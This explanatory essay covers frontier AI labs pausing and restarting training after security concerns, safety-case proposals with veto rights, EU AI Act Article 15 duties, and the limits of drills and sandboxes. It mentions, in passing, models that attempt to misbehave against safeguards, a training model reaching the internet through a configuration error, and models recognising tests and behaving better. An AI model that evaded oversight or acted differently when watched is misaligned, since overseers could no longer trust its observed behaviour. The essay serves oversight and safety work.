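| Work on the model Astra that missed stricter security rules | August 7 | A move to more secure environments | Some work met the rules by August 18 |
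| Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | September 20 | No internet access, repairs, better monitoring and shutdown systems | Training resumed on October 1 |

The pause on Astra followed from OpenAI's existing *Preparedness Framework*, which requires safeguards during development, regardless of release plans, once a model reaches the "Critical" level of capability. On August 7, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused internal work that did not meet stricter rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, confirmed that the model had reached that level.

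OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the secure environments first. This was sensible, because deciding when to end a pause requires safety research to continue during it.

The stated conditions were otherwise vague. "More evidence of alignment" has no threshold or named test, so an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI had met that condition on August 28. About three weeks later, a model in training got limited internet access through a configuration error, and the company paused again. The August measures had therefore not blocked every route to the internet, although OpenAI says it contained the incident. Before restarting in October, OpenAI removed all live internet access from frontier training.

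Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. TechCrunch later reported that the company had delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, a decision Anthropic said was independent of any security incident.

A better restart condition would state in advance which fault must be fixed, which test must show that it is fixed, and who decides. For a training run, it should also name the checkpoint to resume from, because repairing the network doesn't undo what the model has already learned. Work could then resume in stages, starting with a few monitored runs, under a written rule for stopping again.

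### Safety cases for training runs

On September 28, while its training was paused, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be *safety cases*, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

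The proposal includes several checks on the people who want to continue a run, according to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. A member of another team writes a report on weaknesses in the safety case, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If somebody later finds a problem that may invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, a plan for pausing all affected runs takes effect immediately.

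Naming people with a veto partly fills the gap in pause authority that Carlucci and colleagues found. But the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, according to the Indian Express article. They don't apply to a deployed model, so they would not have affected a rollback like that of GPT-4o.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi praises the proposal but doubts it would be enough for sufficiently advanced systems. He would give more people a veto, and he wants a model's attempt to misbehave to count as an incident even if a safeguard blocks it. Counting blocked attempts would also help in monitoring changes of state, because successful attacks are rare and a rise in blocked attempts after a restart may be the earliest evidence that something has gone wrong.

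OpenAI reported in November that it had introduced safety cases and that it now monitors all internal deployments that use tools. Outsiders can't verify much of this. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched every flaw they found that affected its production safeguards, but as of October, neither group had verified the fixes. The public also can't check how strong the evidence in a safety case was or whether anyone has used a veto.

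The same problem affects a later proposal for industry-wide limits. OpenAI suggested requiring companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set level of capability. The proposal would measure capability partly by how well a model predicts text, and OpenAI published scores for its own models. Those scores come from the company's internal code, so nobody else can reproduce them, and its chief scientist acknowledged that they are hard to compare between companies.

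### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act will require some of this work for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 15 requires these systems to be accurate, robust and secure, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. They must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, whether inside the system or in its surroundings. Developers may achieve this through "technical redundancy solutions, which may include backup or fail-safe plans".

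The word "may" leaves the method to the developer, who could meet the duty without a backup if the system is resilient in some other way. However, a system that works well normally but badly on its fallback is hard to describe as performing consistently, so a regulator could reasonably ask for test results from both modes.

Article 15 also requires developers to declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but it does not explicitly require a separate figure for each operating state. A developer could declare the 0.12 percent error rate from the example above, and a customer could not know about the 20 percent figure. Customers who depend on a system should ask for its accuracy in each state.

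These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment reported by The National Law Review postponed them when it entered into force on July 27, 2026. They now apply from December 2, 2027, to high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

### What drills and sandboxes can't do

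A drill changes the system's state, so it can cause the accident it is meant to prevent. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986 during a safety test of whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps until the backup generators started. The operators had switched off the emergency cooling system for the test. The reactor's dangerous design also contributed to the accident.

Before any drill on a live system, engineers should therefore limit how many users it can affect, decide what will make them stop, and test the procedure for stopping. Google's engineers had not tested their stopping procedure. Some drills are too dangerous to run on the real system, such as making a robotaxi hit a person to check whether it stays still afterwards, or letting a filter fail open in front of the public to find out what a dangerous model will do.

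Running the test in a sandbox avoids these dangers but makes it less realistic. A simulated bank may accept idempotency keys forever, while the real one discards them after a day. A simulated supplier won't sell its business over the weekend unless the test's designers included that event. When OpenAI replayed past tasks to test the safeguards on its long-horizon model, it noted that the model would not necessarily misbehave in the same way again, partly because OpenAI could not reconstruct the original environment perfectly. If nothing goes wrong in a replay, the safeguard may therefore have worked, or the model may never have attempted to misbehave.

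Models may also recognize a test and behave better. OpenAI's guidelines recommend tracking how often this happens and setting a threshold that blocks a run from continuing.

Training a model offline is safer, but it creates a later transition to internet access. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes OpenAI's offline training environments. A model trained only in these environments may first have access to the live internet when employees start using it for ordinary work. The developer has no record of how the model behaves with that access, so the change calls for a small number of users, close monitoring and a tested stop procedure.
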